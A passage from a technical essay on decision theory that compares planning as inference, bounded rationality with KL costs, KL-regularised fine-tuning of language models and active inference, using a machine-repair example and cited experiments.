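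Expected code length still ranks the actions correctly, with 1.81 bits for the patch and 2.01 for the overhaul. It is an average of logarithms, whereas conditioning uses the logarithm of an average. In units of utility, conditioning values an action at

(1/β) log E[exp(βu)],

which is 1 for the patch and log 2.2 = 1.14 for the overhaul. This value is never below the expected utility, and it is higher whenever the utility of the result is uncertain. In problems with several steps, the backward pass takes the same kind of average over the next state. Levine points out that one very good outcome can dominate this average even when terrible outcomes are likely, so the agent may take extreme risks.

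Conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of the results. Given an overhaul and success, the probability that the machine works rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 4/2.2 = 0.73. This is correct as an inference about the past, because someone who hears that the overhaul was a success should become more confident that the machine works. But a repairer can only choose the overhaul, not whether it works. Levine describes the planner as assuming some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. If overhauls worked 73% of the time, their expected utility would be 1.455. Subtracting the KL divergence of these chances from the true ones, 0.317 bits, gives the 1.14 above. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this problem "optimistic inference".

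With β = 0.1, the patch again scores higher, at 1.072 against 1.059 for the overhaul. The overhaul scores higher once β exceeds log 1.5, or about 0.58. For small β, as Rosas and colleagues note, the value is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance (in natural logarithms), so reducing β shrinks the bonus for risk. However, a small β also makes the choice almost random. At β = 0.1, the patch has a posterior probability of only 0.503. A large β removes the randomness but makes the planner favour the gamble. At β = 10, the overhaul has a posterior probability of 0.998.

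### Holding the dynamics at their true values

Levine's solution is to use variational inference with a restricted family of trial distributions. A trial distribution over histories normally has two adjustable parts, the probabilities of actions and the probabilities of what happens next. Levine fixes the second part at its true values and adjusts only the policy. The terms for the dynamics then cancel, which leaves expected reward plus an entropy bonus, as when results are certain. The backward pass becomes

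Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

with an ordinary average over the next state s′. The maximum over actions stays soft. The cancellation also helps an agent that learns by trial and error, because it no longer needs to know the probabilities of the transitions.

The table compares the two methods for the patch and the 40% overhaul.

| β | Overhaul's value when conditioning | Probability of overhaul, conditioning | Probability of overhaul, true dynamics |
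|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.998 | 0.20 |

With the true dynamics, the patch is more probable at every β, and a larger β makes the choice more reliable.

As inference, the restricted answer is worse. With β = 1, the chance of success is 0.5 for the patch and 0.55 for the overhaul. The average is 0.525, and its logarithm is −0.93 bits. The best trial distribution with true dynamics gives a lower bound of −1.10 bits, which is 0.17 bits below the exact value. Someone who only wanted an accurate posterior would have no reason to impose the restriction. It is imposed because the agent in the decision problem controls only its actions.

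Rosas and colleagues describe this with two scales, one for the agent's choices and one for chance. Each scale sets how heavily the corresponding average weights the best case. A scale of zero gives an ordinary average, and an infinite scale gives the maximum.

| Scale for actions | Scale for chance | Method |
|---|---|---|
| β | β | Conditioning on success |
| β | 0 | Levine's solution |
| Infinite | 0 | Maximizing expected utility |
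| Infinite | β | Risk-seeking, without random choices |
| Infinite | Negative | Risk-averse, without random choices |

For example, with a scale of −1 for chance, the overhaul is worth only 0.51. As that scale approaches minus infinity, the agent plans for the worst possible result. Conditioning on success makes the two scales equal, so no value of β gives a planner that is both decisive and indifferent to risk.

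### Four kinds of inference

Researchers have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues distinguish them by the entropy term in each objective. The rest of the objective is always the average log-probability of the transitions plus β times the reward.

The differences show up in the earlier case of the repairer who can examine the frame before acting. The frame is sound with probability 0.6, and the best policy, overhauling sound machines and patching the others, has an expected utility of 1.6. With β = 1, the four types of inference work as follows:

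- Marginal inference adds up every combination of frame and action: 0.6 × (4 + 2) + 0.4 × (1 + 2) = 4.8.
- MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable combination, a sound frame and an overhaul: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.
- Marginal MAP inference chooses one action in advance and averages over frames. The overhaul is best: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8.
- Planning inference chooses the best action for each frame and then averages: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2.

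In the next table, x is the current state, a is the action and x′ is the next state. Every type except MAP also includes the entropy of the first state.

| Inference | Entropy added at each step | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | H(x′ given x, a) + H(a given x) | log 4.8 = 2.26 |
| Planning | H(x′ given x, a) | log 3.2 = 1.68 |
| Marginal MAP | H(x′ given x, a) + H(a given x) − H(a) | log 2.8 = 1.49 |
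| MAP | None | log 2.4 = 1.26 |

Marginal inference rewards random actions through the term H(a given x), which planning inference leaves out. Marginal MAP keeps that term but subtracts H(a), so it penalizes any dependence of the action on the state. A marginal MAP planner therefore cannot count on being able to react to the state. It would accept an offer to exchange the machine for one with a utility of 1.55, because it values the repair at 1.49. A planner using planning inference or expected utility would decline.

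When outcomes are certain and the initial state is known, the agent has nothing to react to, so marginal MAP, like MAP, agrees with planning. When outcomes are random, marginal MAP gives the tightest lower bound on the planning value of any standard type of inference. It is also the hardest to compute, and exact marginal MAP is intractable even for an ordinary Markov decision process. Planning inference on the same process takes one backward and one forward pass and reproduces value iteration, a standard planning algorithm.

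Planning inference does not by itself remove the optimism about luck. With β = 1, it still assigns the 40% overhaul a value of 1.14 and ranks it above the patch. The trial distribution can differ from the true dynamics, with a penalty of 1/β units of utility per bit of KL divergence. As β approaches zero, this penalty grows without limit, so the trial distribution has to match the true dynamics, and the problem becomes a known linear program for maximizing expected reward. The choice does not become random in this limit, because the objective contains no bonus for random actions.

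*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) links this result to code length by showing that the reward term is, up to a constant and a factor of −1/β, the cross-entropy between the states the plan leads to and a preference distribution proportional to exp(βR). This preference distribution is the same as the goal distribution. Changing β affects choices here, unlike in the code-length identity, because the penalty for altering the dynamics does not scale with β.

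Later work has adopted the planning entropy. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) rewrites it as an extra term in the variational free energy, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) says it turns marginal inference into policy optimization.

### Tests of the four types

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested their analysis on 5,000 small synthetic problems with random dynamics. Each problem had binary variables and actions, four time steps, and a single reward of 1 for getting one particular variable into the right state at the end. They controlled how random the dynamics were, from 0 (every result is certain) to 1 (all results are equally likely). Because the problems were small, they could compute the exact value under each type of inference. They also ran value belief propagation, their approximate algorithm for planning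 inference, which is meant for problems with too many states to list.

In the most random problems, value belief propagation estimated the best achievable utility more accurately and chose better first actions than any other type of inference, including exact marginal MAP. In nearly deterministic problems, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better, because their objective is almost right there and they make no approximation error. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the wrong objective or the approximation causes more error.

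Another test is designed to expose the inability to plan for reactions. An agent moves among six locations and has to be at location 0, the goal, after the last step. It can also turn a knob with settings from 0 to 5. With the knob at 5, the agent can move to any location, but the move that reaches the goal depends on where it is. With the knob at 0, any move takes it to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 with the knob at 5 and 0.33 with any lower setting. Turning the knob moves the agent to a random location other than the goal, so it cannot know in advance where it will be.

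Value belief propagation left the knob at 5, waited, and jumped to the goal on the last step, for a reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the knob down to 0 and earned 0.33. It replanned after every step, but each new plan was a fixed sequence of actions. An agent with perfect MAP inference would average about 0.13. The gap depends partly on the task's design, and the researchers say they could make it arbitrarily large by adding states and steps.

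The third set of tests used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems per domain and rewards averaged over 30 simulations per problem. Value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods in the four domains that were almost deterministic, with randomness below 0.05. In the other two, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23), it clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC, a marginal MAP planner that had finished second in the 2018 competition. None of the six domains was as random as the synthetic problems in which planning inference did best, so these results support the theory only at mild levels of randomness.

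### A posterior over policies

Another way to avoid counting luck as choice is to infer the whole policy, which luck cannot alter. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) gives each deterministic policy a weight of exp(J), where J is its expected total reward, and the agent acts by sampling from the resulting posterior. This method averages over chance before exponentiating, whereas conditioning on success exponentiates first. In the repair example, the patch has a weight of 2^1 = 2 and the 40% overhaul has a weight of 2^0.8 = 1.74, so the patch is more probable, as it is for every β.

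Tolpin illustrates the difference with a single choice between two actions that each pay 1 or nothing. If the first pays half the time and the second never pays, the policy posterior gives the first action probability 0.62 (Tolpin uses base e), and conditioning on success gives it 0.65. Levine's method also gives 0.62, because it agrees with the policy posterior whenever there is only one decision. All of these methods rank the actions correctly when the payoffs are 1 or nothing. The ranking can reverse only when the nonzero payoffs differ in size, as with the patch and the overhaul.

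The policy posterior and Levine's method differ when the agent can return to the same state. In another of Tolpin's examples, "stop" ends the task with a reward of 1, and "wait" earns nothing and either ends the task or returns the agent to the same choice, with equal probability. A policy that always waits has an expected reward of 0, so the policy posterior gives "stop" a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.73. Levine's method gives it a probability of 0.55, because its objective rewards every new random choice and waiting may lead to another one. The policy posterior adds no bonus for returning, because each policy makes the same choice every time.

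The number of policies still affects the result. In the factory example, the manager can either earn 3 today or service the machine and make one of three products tomorrow, each worth 2. With β = 1, the policy posterior gives servicing a probability of 1/3. If two of the products were worthless, this probability would fall to 1/5, because the posterior also includes policies that service the machine and then make a worthless product. A competent manager would never make those products, so they should not affect the decision.

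Tolpin's experiments show that an approximate algorithm can bring back the luck problem. The algorithm tries ten candidate policies at once and copies the more successful ones. In one test, the agent started on a grid next to a swamp worth −5 and near a goal worth 5, and its moves went as intended only half the time. When all the candidates faced the same random outcomes, the algorithm mostly learned to move away from the swamp first. When the outcomes were drawn separately for each candidate, it copied the lucky ones and often took the short, dangerous route.

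### When the environment is unknown

So far the planner has known the probabilities, but a reinforcement learner usually has to discover them, and its actions determine what it discovers. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the standard construction handles this badly because it replaces unknown rewards with their current averages.

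The counterexample has N actions and many rounds. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. The remaining actions pay slightly less than 1. If there are more than three rounds, the agent should try action 2 immediately, since one trial reveals its payoff, then keep it if it pays 2 and otherwise switch to action 1. But the average reward of action 2 is 0, so soft Q-learning, the algorithm that follows from the standard construction, gives it a low weight. With ten actions, it chooses action 2 about 5% of the time when β = 1 and about 0.3% of the time when β = 5.

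O'Donoghue and colleagues measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment. The best possible strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to N with the best choice of β, and typically exponentially with other choices.

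They recommend K-learning, an algorithm that O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. It averages the exponentiated reward over the agent's beliefs about the environment, rather than exponentiating the average reward. With β = 1, action 2 scores (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.13 and action 1 scores 2. With β = 5, the scores are 512 and 32, and an agent with ten actions would try action 2 about 64% of the time. K-learning's regret in this problem is at most 2.2.

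This is the same kind of average that made the 40% overhaul look better than the patch. It is useful here because the agent can learn the payoff of action 2 once and benefit in every later round. A repairer who already knows that 40% of overhauls work gets no such benefit from one more attempt. K-learning separates the two kinds of uncertainty by exponentiating each action's long-run value, which is already an ordinary average over luck.

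A maximizer of expected utility needs no bonus for exploring, because its expected utility over all the rounds already includes the value of what it will learn. O'Donoghue and colleagues make this point when they write that reinforcement learning was an inference problem all along. However, the exact calculation is infeasible in most problems because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. K-learning and Thompson sampling are tractable approximations.

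They also tested the algorithms on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and can go left or right. Going right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with grid size, while K-learning and Thompson sampling could still solve large grids. The same pattern appeared with neural networks.

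Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, show that it is not enough to have the agent choose each action with the probability, given its beliefs, that the action is optimal. In their example, an agent walks along a chain of states, receives a small negative reward per step, and can leave at any point. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Going on is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 in every state, so the agent would continue with probability 1/2 at each step. In a chain of 20 states, it would need about 524,000 attempts on average to reach the end, as would soft Q-learning.

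Such an agent behaves inconsistently. Leaving at once or walking to the end could be optimal, but taking a penalty for a few steps and then leaving cannot be. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore use the probability that an action is optimal given that the earlier actions were optimal. After the first step, continuing has probability 1, and the agent reaches the end in two attempts on average. Thompson sampling achieves the same by keeping one sampled environment for the whole attempt.

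These conditional probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so an algorithm called VAPOR approximates them. It adds a bonus for uncertain rewards and adjusts the bonus's strength separately for each state and action. VAPOR learned the DeepSea task faster than both K-learning and Thompson sampling. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched the peak performance of a similar agent without the bonus after about half as much play. It needed about two thirds as much play as an agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

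The criticism applies mainly to problems where exploration is the difficulty. Both papers acknowledge that algorithms based on the standard construction perform very well elsewhere. Another approach keeps the optimality variables and treats the unknown rewards as hidden states. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) does this for choices among options whose payoffs drift over time, even while nobody is choosing them. The agent conditions on success in all future rounds, and exploration follows from the posterior without a separate bonus. The calculation is much easier than finding the optimal solution because it handles each option separately, while the optimal solution depends on the states of all the options at once. However, it solves a different problem from maximizing expected reward, so the resulting choices need not be optimal.

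## Bounded rationality: utility minus the cost of departing from a default

A repairer in a hurry may do the usual thing instead of the best thing. Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun, Naftali Tishby and others developed information-theoretic bounded rationality, which explains such choices by the cost of deliberation. Its formula for choice is almost the same as that of planning as inference, but it has no invented success event. In this theory, choices are random because the decision-maker lacks the resources to find the best action every time.

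### The objective and its solution

In the version that Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) present in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, the decision-maker starts with a default policy p0 and moves to a new distribution p that maximizes

E[u] − (1/β) KL(p‖p0).

Each bit of departure from the default costs 1/β units of utility. To find the best p, let

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(βu(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p0(x) exp(βu(x)).

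Taking the logarithm of p* and averaging under any other distribution p gives

E[u] − (1/β) KL(p‖p0) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p*).

For positive β, the right-hand side is largest when p = p*, because the last term is then zero. The maximum, (1/β) log Z, is the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed utility that the decision-maker would accept in place of the decision and the effort of thinking about it.

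Suppose a repairer's default is to replace a part 10% of the time, patch the machine 30% of the time and do nothing 60% of the time. These actions leave the machine working, limping and broken for certain. With β = 1 (and exp and log in base 2, as before):

| Action | Default | Utility | Default × 2^u | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Patch | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
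| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.375 |

The weights add up to Z = 1.6. Deliberation raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.875 and moves the choice probabilities 0.197 bits from the default, so the certainty equivalent is 0.875 − 0.197 = 0.678, which is also log 1.6. Always replacing the part would have an expected utility of 2, but it is 3.32 bits from the default, so its net value is 2 − 3.32 = −1.32.

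With a uniform default, the objective is utility plus entropy, up to a constant, which is the objective of maximum-entropy control. A default can also make the result independent of how one counts the options. If the repairer has three colours of patch, each with a default probability of 0.1, the new probability of each colour is 0.125, and the total probability of patching is still 0.375.

### What β does

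| β | Replace, patch, do nothing | Expected utility | Bits from default | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.03, 0.19, 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.35, 0.18 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.909, 0.085, 0.005 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 1.36 |
| ∞ | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 3.32 | 2 |

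As β approaches zero, the penalty for each bit of deliberation grows so large that the repairer keeps to the default. As β grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the repairer always takes the best action, provided its default probability isn't zero, because no value of β can make the repairer take an action that the default rules out.

When β is negative, the penalty changes sign and p* minimizes the objective instead of maximizing it. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) calls an agent who chooses this way "anti-rational". Negative values make more sense for events the agent doesn't control, where they describe risk aversion, as in the previous section.

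Ortega and colleagues use a negative β to explain the Ellsberg paradox. One box holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first box whether the winning colour is black or white, although no single estimate of the second box's contents would make that box the worse bet for both colours. If a win has utility 1, every mixture is equally likely, and β is −1 for the uncertainty about the mixture, either bet on the second box is worth about 0.47, compared with 0.5 for the first.

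In the code-length identity, β has no effect on behaviour, so always replacing the part is better than the default policy for every positive β. For a bounded repairer, always replacing the part is worth 2 − 3.32/β and the default is worth 0.5, so always replacing is better only if β is above about 2.2. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change what an expected utility maximizer does, but it has the same effect on the bounded repairer as doubling β, and raises the probability of replacing the part from 0.25 to 0.47.

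The KL terms also differ. In the identity, the KL term measures distance from the goal distribution g, and its entropy part cancels against H(p). Here it measures distance from a default policy and nothing cancels it, so it remains as a penalty that the decision-maker weighs against utility.

### Why the cost is a KL divergence

Ortega and Braun give a physical argument for a logarithmic cost. When a piston confines a gas molecule to a fraction p of a box's volume at constant temperature, the work required is proportional to −log p, so each halving of the volume takes the same amount of work and fixes one more bit about the molecule's position. Turning a coin, a door or a train to a chosen position also fixes bits, but takes more work per bit. The argument therefore supports this form of cost but doesn't determine the cost per bit for a person or a computer.

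They also derive the logarithm from axioms much like those they used to convert probability into utility, but now improbable results have higher costs, and costs add up over successive steps. These axioms are more plausible for costs than for utilities, because an improbable option usually takes longer to find by random search but needn't be worse.

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, examine how a wide class of possible costs behaves when someone splits a decision into stages. The repairer could first decide whether to do anything, and then choose between replacing and patching. The probability of doing something rises from 0.4 to 0.625, which costs 0.148 bits. If the repairer does something, the probability of replacing the part rises from 0.25 to 0.4, which costs 0.078 bits. The second stage happens 62.5%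 of the time, so the average total is 0.148 + 0.625 × 0.078 = 0.197 bits, the same as for the single decision.

Other measures of departure don't have this property. One alternative averages the squared relative change in each probability, weighted by the default. It gives 0.328 for the single decision but only 0.286 for the two stages, so the repairer could save effort just by splitting the decision. Gottwald and Braun prove that splitting a decision never raises the cost for a large family of measures, the f-divergences, and that within this family only multiples of KL divergence always stay the same. They suggest that KL divergence might represent the minimum cost of a decision, whatever the procedure.

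Additivity is still an assumption about the resource. If a repairer has to fetch different tools for each stage, splitting the work into two stages takes more effort than doing it in one, and KL divergence leaves out the extra effort.

### Choosing by sampling

A decision-maker can choose actions with the probabilities p* without calculating them. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure for this called rejection sampling. The repairer draws an action at random from the default and accepts it with probability exp(β[u − u_max]), where u_max is the highest possible utility. If the repairer rejects the action, they draw again. With β = 1, the repairer accepts replacing the part every time it is drawn, patching half the time and doing nothing a quarter of the time.

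Each draw therefore ends the search with probability 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.4. Dividing each term by 0.4 gives the probabilities in the table, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. The search takes 2.5 draws on average with β = 1, 4.7 with β = 2 and 9.1 with β = 5. As β grows without limit, the average approaches ten draws, the average number needed for replacement to come up by chance.

With only three actions, comparing them all would be quicker, but sampling is useful when there are too many options to list. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that the number of draws grew roughly in proportion to β. The number of draws doesn't depend on how many options there are if the proportions of good and bad ones stay the same. The draws can also run in parallel, since accepting an option doesn't require comparing it with the others.

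However, the KL term measures only part of the work of sampling. With β = 1, the logarithm of the expected number of draws is log 2.5 = 1.32 bits. The KL divergence accounts for only 0.20 of these, and the other 1.12 come from the gap between the average utility, 0.875, and the maximum, 2. A repairer who doesn't know the maximum and sets u_max to 3 to be safe will need five draws on average instead of 2.5, even though the final probabilities, and therefore the KL divergence, are the same.

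### Objections to the cost

In their 2020 paper on the two kinds of free energy, Gottwald and Braun point out that a cost of this form depends only on the initial and final distributions. If one repairer reads the manual for a minute, another tests parts for an hour, and both move from the default to the same p, their costs are equal. If a third thinks for an hour and concludes that the default was right, the cost is zero.

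Gottwald and Braun answer that KL divergence can stand in for a single resource, such as time, when only that resource varies. If time, memory and energy all matter, a single number doesn't determine how to trade them off without further assumptions about the process. For example, the theory can predict how one repairer's choices change with the deadline, but not whether a minute with the manual is a better use of resources than an hour of testing.

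Engineers can specify a utility function, but an observer has to infer it from behaviour, and may need strong assumptions to do so, for example that earlier choices and the context don't affect the current choice.

Another objection is that the theory replaces one optimization problem with a harder one. Finding the best trade-off between utility and the cost of thinking also takes thought, which has its own cost, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues reply that the decision-maker doesn't consider the cost. It tries to maximize utility until it runs out of resources at an unpredictable moment, and an outside observer then describes the result as if it were the best trade-off. Gottwald and Braun accept this "as if" interpretation, but conclude that the theory provides a standard of comparison and usually doesn't describe a mechanism.

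Rejection sampling shows that the reply can work, since the sampler produces p* without ever computing a KL divergence. But not every interrupted search produces p*. A repairer who considers the actions in a fixed order until time runs out will generally choose them with different probabilities.

### Puzzles under time pressure

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the theory on 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and the subject had to choose three colours that matched every patch in at least one position. Only one of the eight possible answers was correct. After 90 training trials of 10 seconds each, every subject completed 285 test trials of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. Subjects didn't know in advance how long a trial would last, so they couldn't adapt their strategy to it.

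For each subject, the researchers fitted one default distribution over answers, one utility function for each puzzle and one β for each duration. As with inverse reinforcement learning, choices in a single condition determine β and utility only in combination. If we assume that utilities don't depend on the time available, we can compare the values of β by varying the time while keeping the puzzles the same.

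The fitted β rose with the time allowed, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. With less time, the subjects' answers moved towards the default, which favoured the answer that had been correct most often. The average divergence between the model and the observed choices was 0.0347 bits, significantly smaller than the 0.0498 bits for a model with a uniform default.

This supports the idea that people under pressure fall back on habit instead of choosing uniformly at random. The comparison somewhat favours the theory, though, because the researchers estimated the default from the same test trials they used to measure the error. The fitted "utility" also seems to include skill, since it was relatively flat for a puzzle the subjects had not practised, although there is no reason to think they cared less about solving it. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced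 choice task* applies the same model to a binary classification task, again with varying resources.

### Rational inattention

Economists use a similar cost in the theory of rational inattention, which Gottwald and Braun trace to a 2003 paper by Christopher Sims. Here the cost is for information about the state of the world. It equals the mutual information between state and choice, which is the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities in each state and the overall choice probabilities. The overall probabilities are the default, so the default depends on the decision-maker's own policy and is not a fixed habit.

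In the earlier example where overhauls work only if the frame is sound, a complete inspection raises expected utility from 1.2 to 1.6. But it takes 0.97 bits, and with β = 1, subtracting these leaves 0.63. The best policy is a very rough inspection, after which the repairer overhauls 8/9 of the machines with sound frames and 2/3 of those with cracked ones. This takes 0.05 bits per machine and has an expected utility of 1.27, or 1.21 after subtracting the bits. If β is below log 1.5, or about 0.58, the best policy is not to inspect.

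### The imaginary adversary

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) shows that the same objective describes a game. After the agent chooses p, an imaginary adversary subtracts an amount C(x) from the utility of each action. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with βC(x) and is larger for actions that are likely under the default.

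The adversary's best response is to impose the highest costs on the actions whose probability has risen most. In the repair example with β = 1, the costs are 1.32 for replacing, 0.32 for patching and −0.68 for doing nothing, up to a constant. Subtracting them from the utilities of 2, 1 and 0 leaves 0.68 in every case, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action. A repairer who always replaced the part would face a cost of 3.32, for a net utility of −1.32. Randomizing therefore protects the agent, though it needs less protection when β is higher because attacks are penalized more heavily.

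The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't show that a bounded decision-maker actually has an opponent. It also gives someone with plenty of time to think a reason to randomize if they don't trust the stated payoffs.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often maximize expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. This is the bounded-rational objective, with the original model as the default, complete answers as actions and reward as utility. In papers on fine-tuning, β usually denotes the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here. The penalty is partly meant to stop the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time, but researchers disagree about how well it does this.

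Much of the recent work concerns tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training on these tasks often makes a model more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to find at least one right answer in many attempts.

In theory, the penalty should prevent this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that the solution multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so right answers keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the original model gives one right answer with probability 0.2, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.7. With β = 5, these probabilities become 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. As β grows, the solution approaches the original model restricted to right answers.

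*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a model with a KL penalty cannot collapse, because every action possible under the default keeps a positive probability. This guarantee is weak because that probability can be very small. In the repair example with β = 5, the probability of doing nothing is only 0.005.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all right answers, the ideal solution is itself often concentrated. If two right answers earn the same reward and the original model gives one a thousand times as often as the other, the solution keeps that ratio, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. With β = 20, a reward advantage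 of 0.5 multiplies the ratio of the probabilities by 1,024. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards so that all high-reward answers get substantial probability, and they report greater variety in both language models and models that generate molecules.

Dymetman and GX-Chen's group agree on the formula. The ideal solution preserves the original model's variety among equally good answers but doesn't add to it.

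A trained model may also fail to reach the ideal solution. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is right if its first and last symbols match. The model can only use the middle symbol to choose the last one, so it can't represent the ideal solution. Its entropy was about 3.1 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) with a strong penalty and 0.04 with a very weak one. At β = 5 (in natural logarithms), three of the nine right sequences, 000, 111 and 222, together had 97% of the probability. The sequence 000 alone had 97% at β = 10, so the model was nearly always right, but only because it nearly always produced the same sequence. Gradient ascent also led to collapse at large β even when the model could represent the ideal solution.

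*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing KL(p‖p*), which increases a lot when a model gives answers that are very rare under p*, but only a little when it leaves out some common ones. However, p* still minimizes this divergence over all distributions, so the direction can cause collapse only if the model or the training process can't reach p*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes collapse to the expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts its effect and needs careful tuning.

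β is hard to tune because the same value affects models differently. By Dymetman's formula, a model that starts with 10% right answers needs a β of 4.4 to reach 90%, while one that starts with 50% needs 2.2 (in natural logarithms). *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the starting point. In its analysis, the penalty preserves variety but somewhat lowers training accuracy. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the original model is already capable, but the penalty can limit how much a weak one improves.

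Dymetman suggests training with other divergences that reward the model for covering all the right answers. In the three-symbol example, the model that minimized the KL divergence in the opposite direction kept much more of the variety, but only 39% of its sequences were right.

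## Active inference: preferences written as expectations

Bounded rationality penalizes a decision-maker for departing from a default policy, whereas active inference penalizes an agent for departing from a distribution over outcomes. Active inference treats this distribution as the agent's prior expectation of what it will observe. For example, an animal that prefers to be warm "expects" to be warm and acts to make it so.

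Active inference grew out of Karl Friston's free energy principle. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) summarizes the principle as the claim that the brain seeks to minimize surprise. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it is also a code length. Gottwald and Braun trace the principle's biological content to homeostasis, the ability of organisms to keep quantities such as blood sugar within a preferred range. Active inference replaces the target value used in traditional accounts of homeostasis with a target distribution that makes preferred observations probable.

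This is the goal distribution g, except that it often covers observations instead of states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, define the cost of an observation o as −log g(o). The agent also has an ordinary forecasting model, which gives the distribution p over the states and observations that would follow from each plan. (Papers on active inference call a plan a "policy" but usually mean a fixed sequence of actions.)

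### Expected free energy

Active inference agents score plans by their expected free energy, G, and lower scores are better. Let s be the hidden state that a plan leads to and o the observation that follows. Then

G = Σ p(o) [−log g(o)] − I,

where I is the expected information gain. This is the average KL divergence between what the agent would believe about s after seeing o and what it believes beforehand. An equivalent formula is

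G = KL(p(o)‖g(o)) + Σ p(s) H(o given s).

Friston and colleagues call the first term risk and the second ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state. The formulas agree because the expected code length is H(o) plus the risk, and the information gain is H(o) minus the ambiguity. The agent usually chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), so even bad plans have some chance of being chosen.

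In a comment on johnswentworth's post, mattmacdermott pointed out that the first term of the first formula is the expected code length in the identity, with p as M1 and g as M2. According to the comment, Friston noted in a talk that dropping the information gain leaves expected utility. So as a standard for judging plans, active inference differs from expected utility theory only in the information gain term, I.

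### The reward for information

Suppose the repairer sees the machine only through a gauge, and the preference distribution (with β = 1) assigns probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to the readings "working", "limping" and "broken". The table gives each quantity in bits.

| Situation | Expected code length | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine works, gauge accurate | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
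| Machine's condition random, matching g, gauge accurate | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine limps, gauge readings random, matching g | 1.38 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Machine broken, gauge accurate | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |

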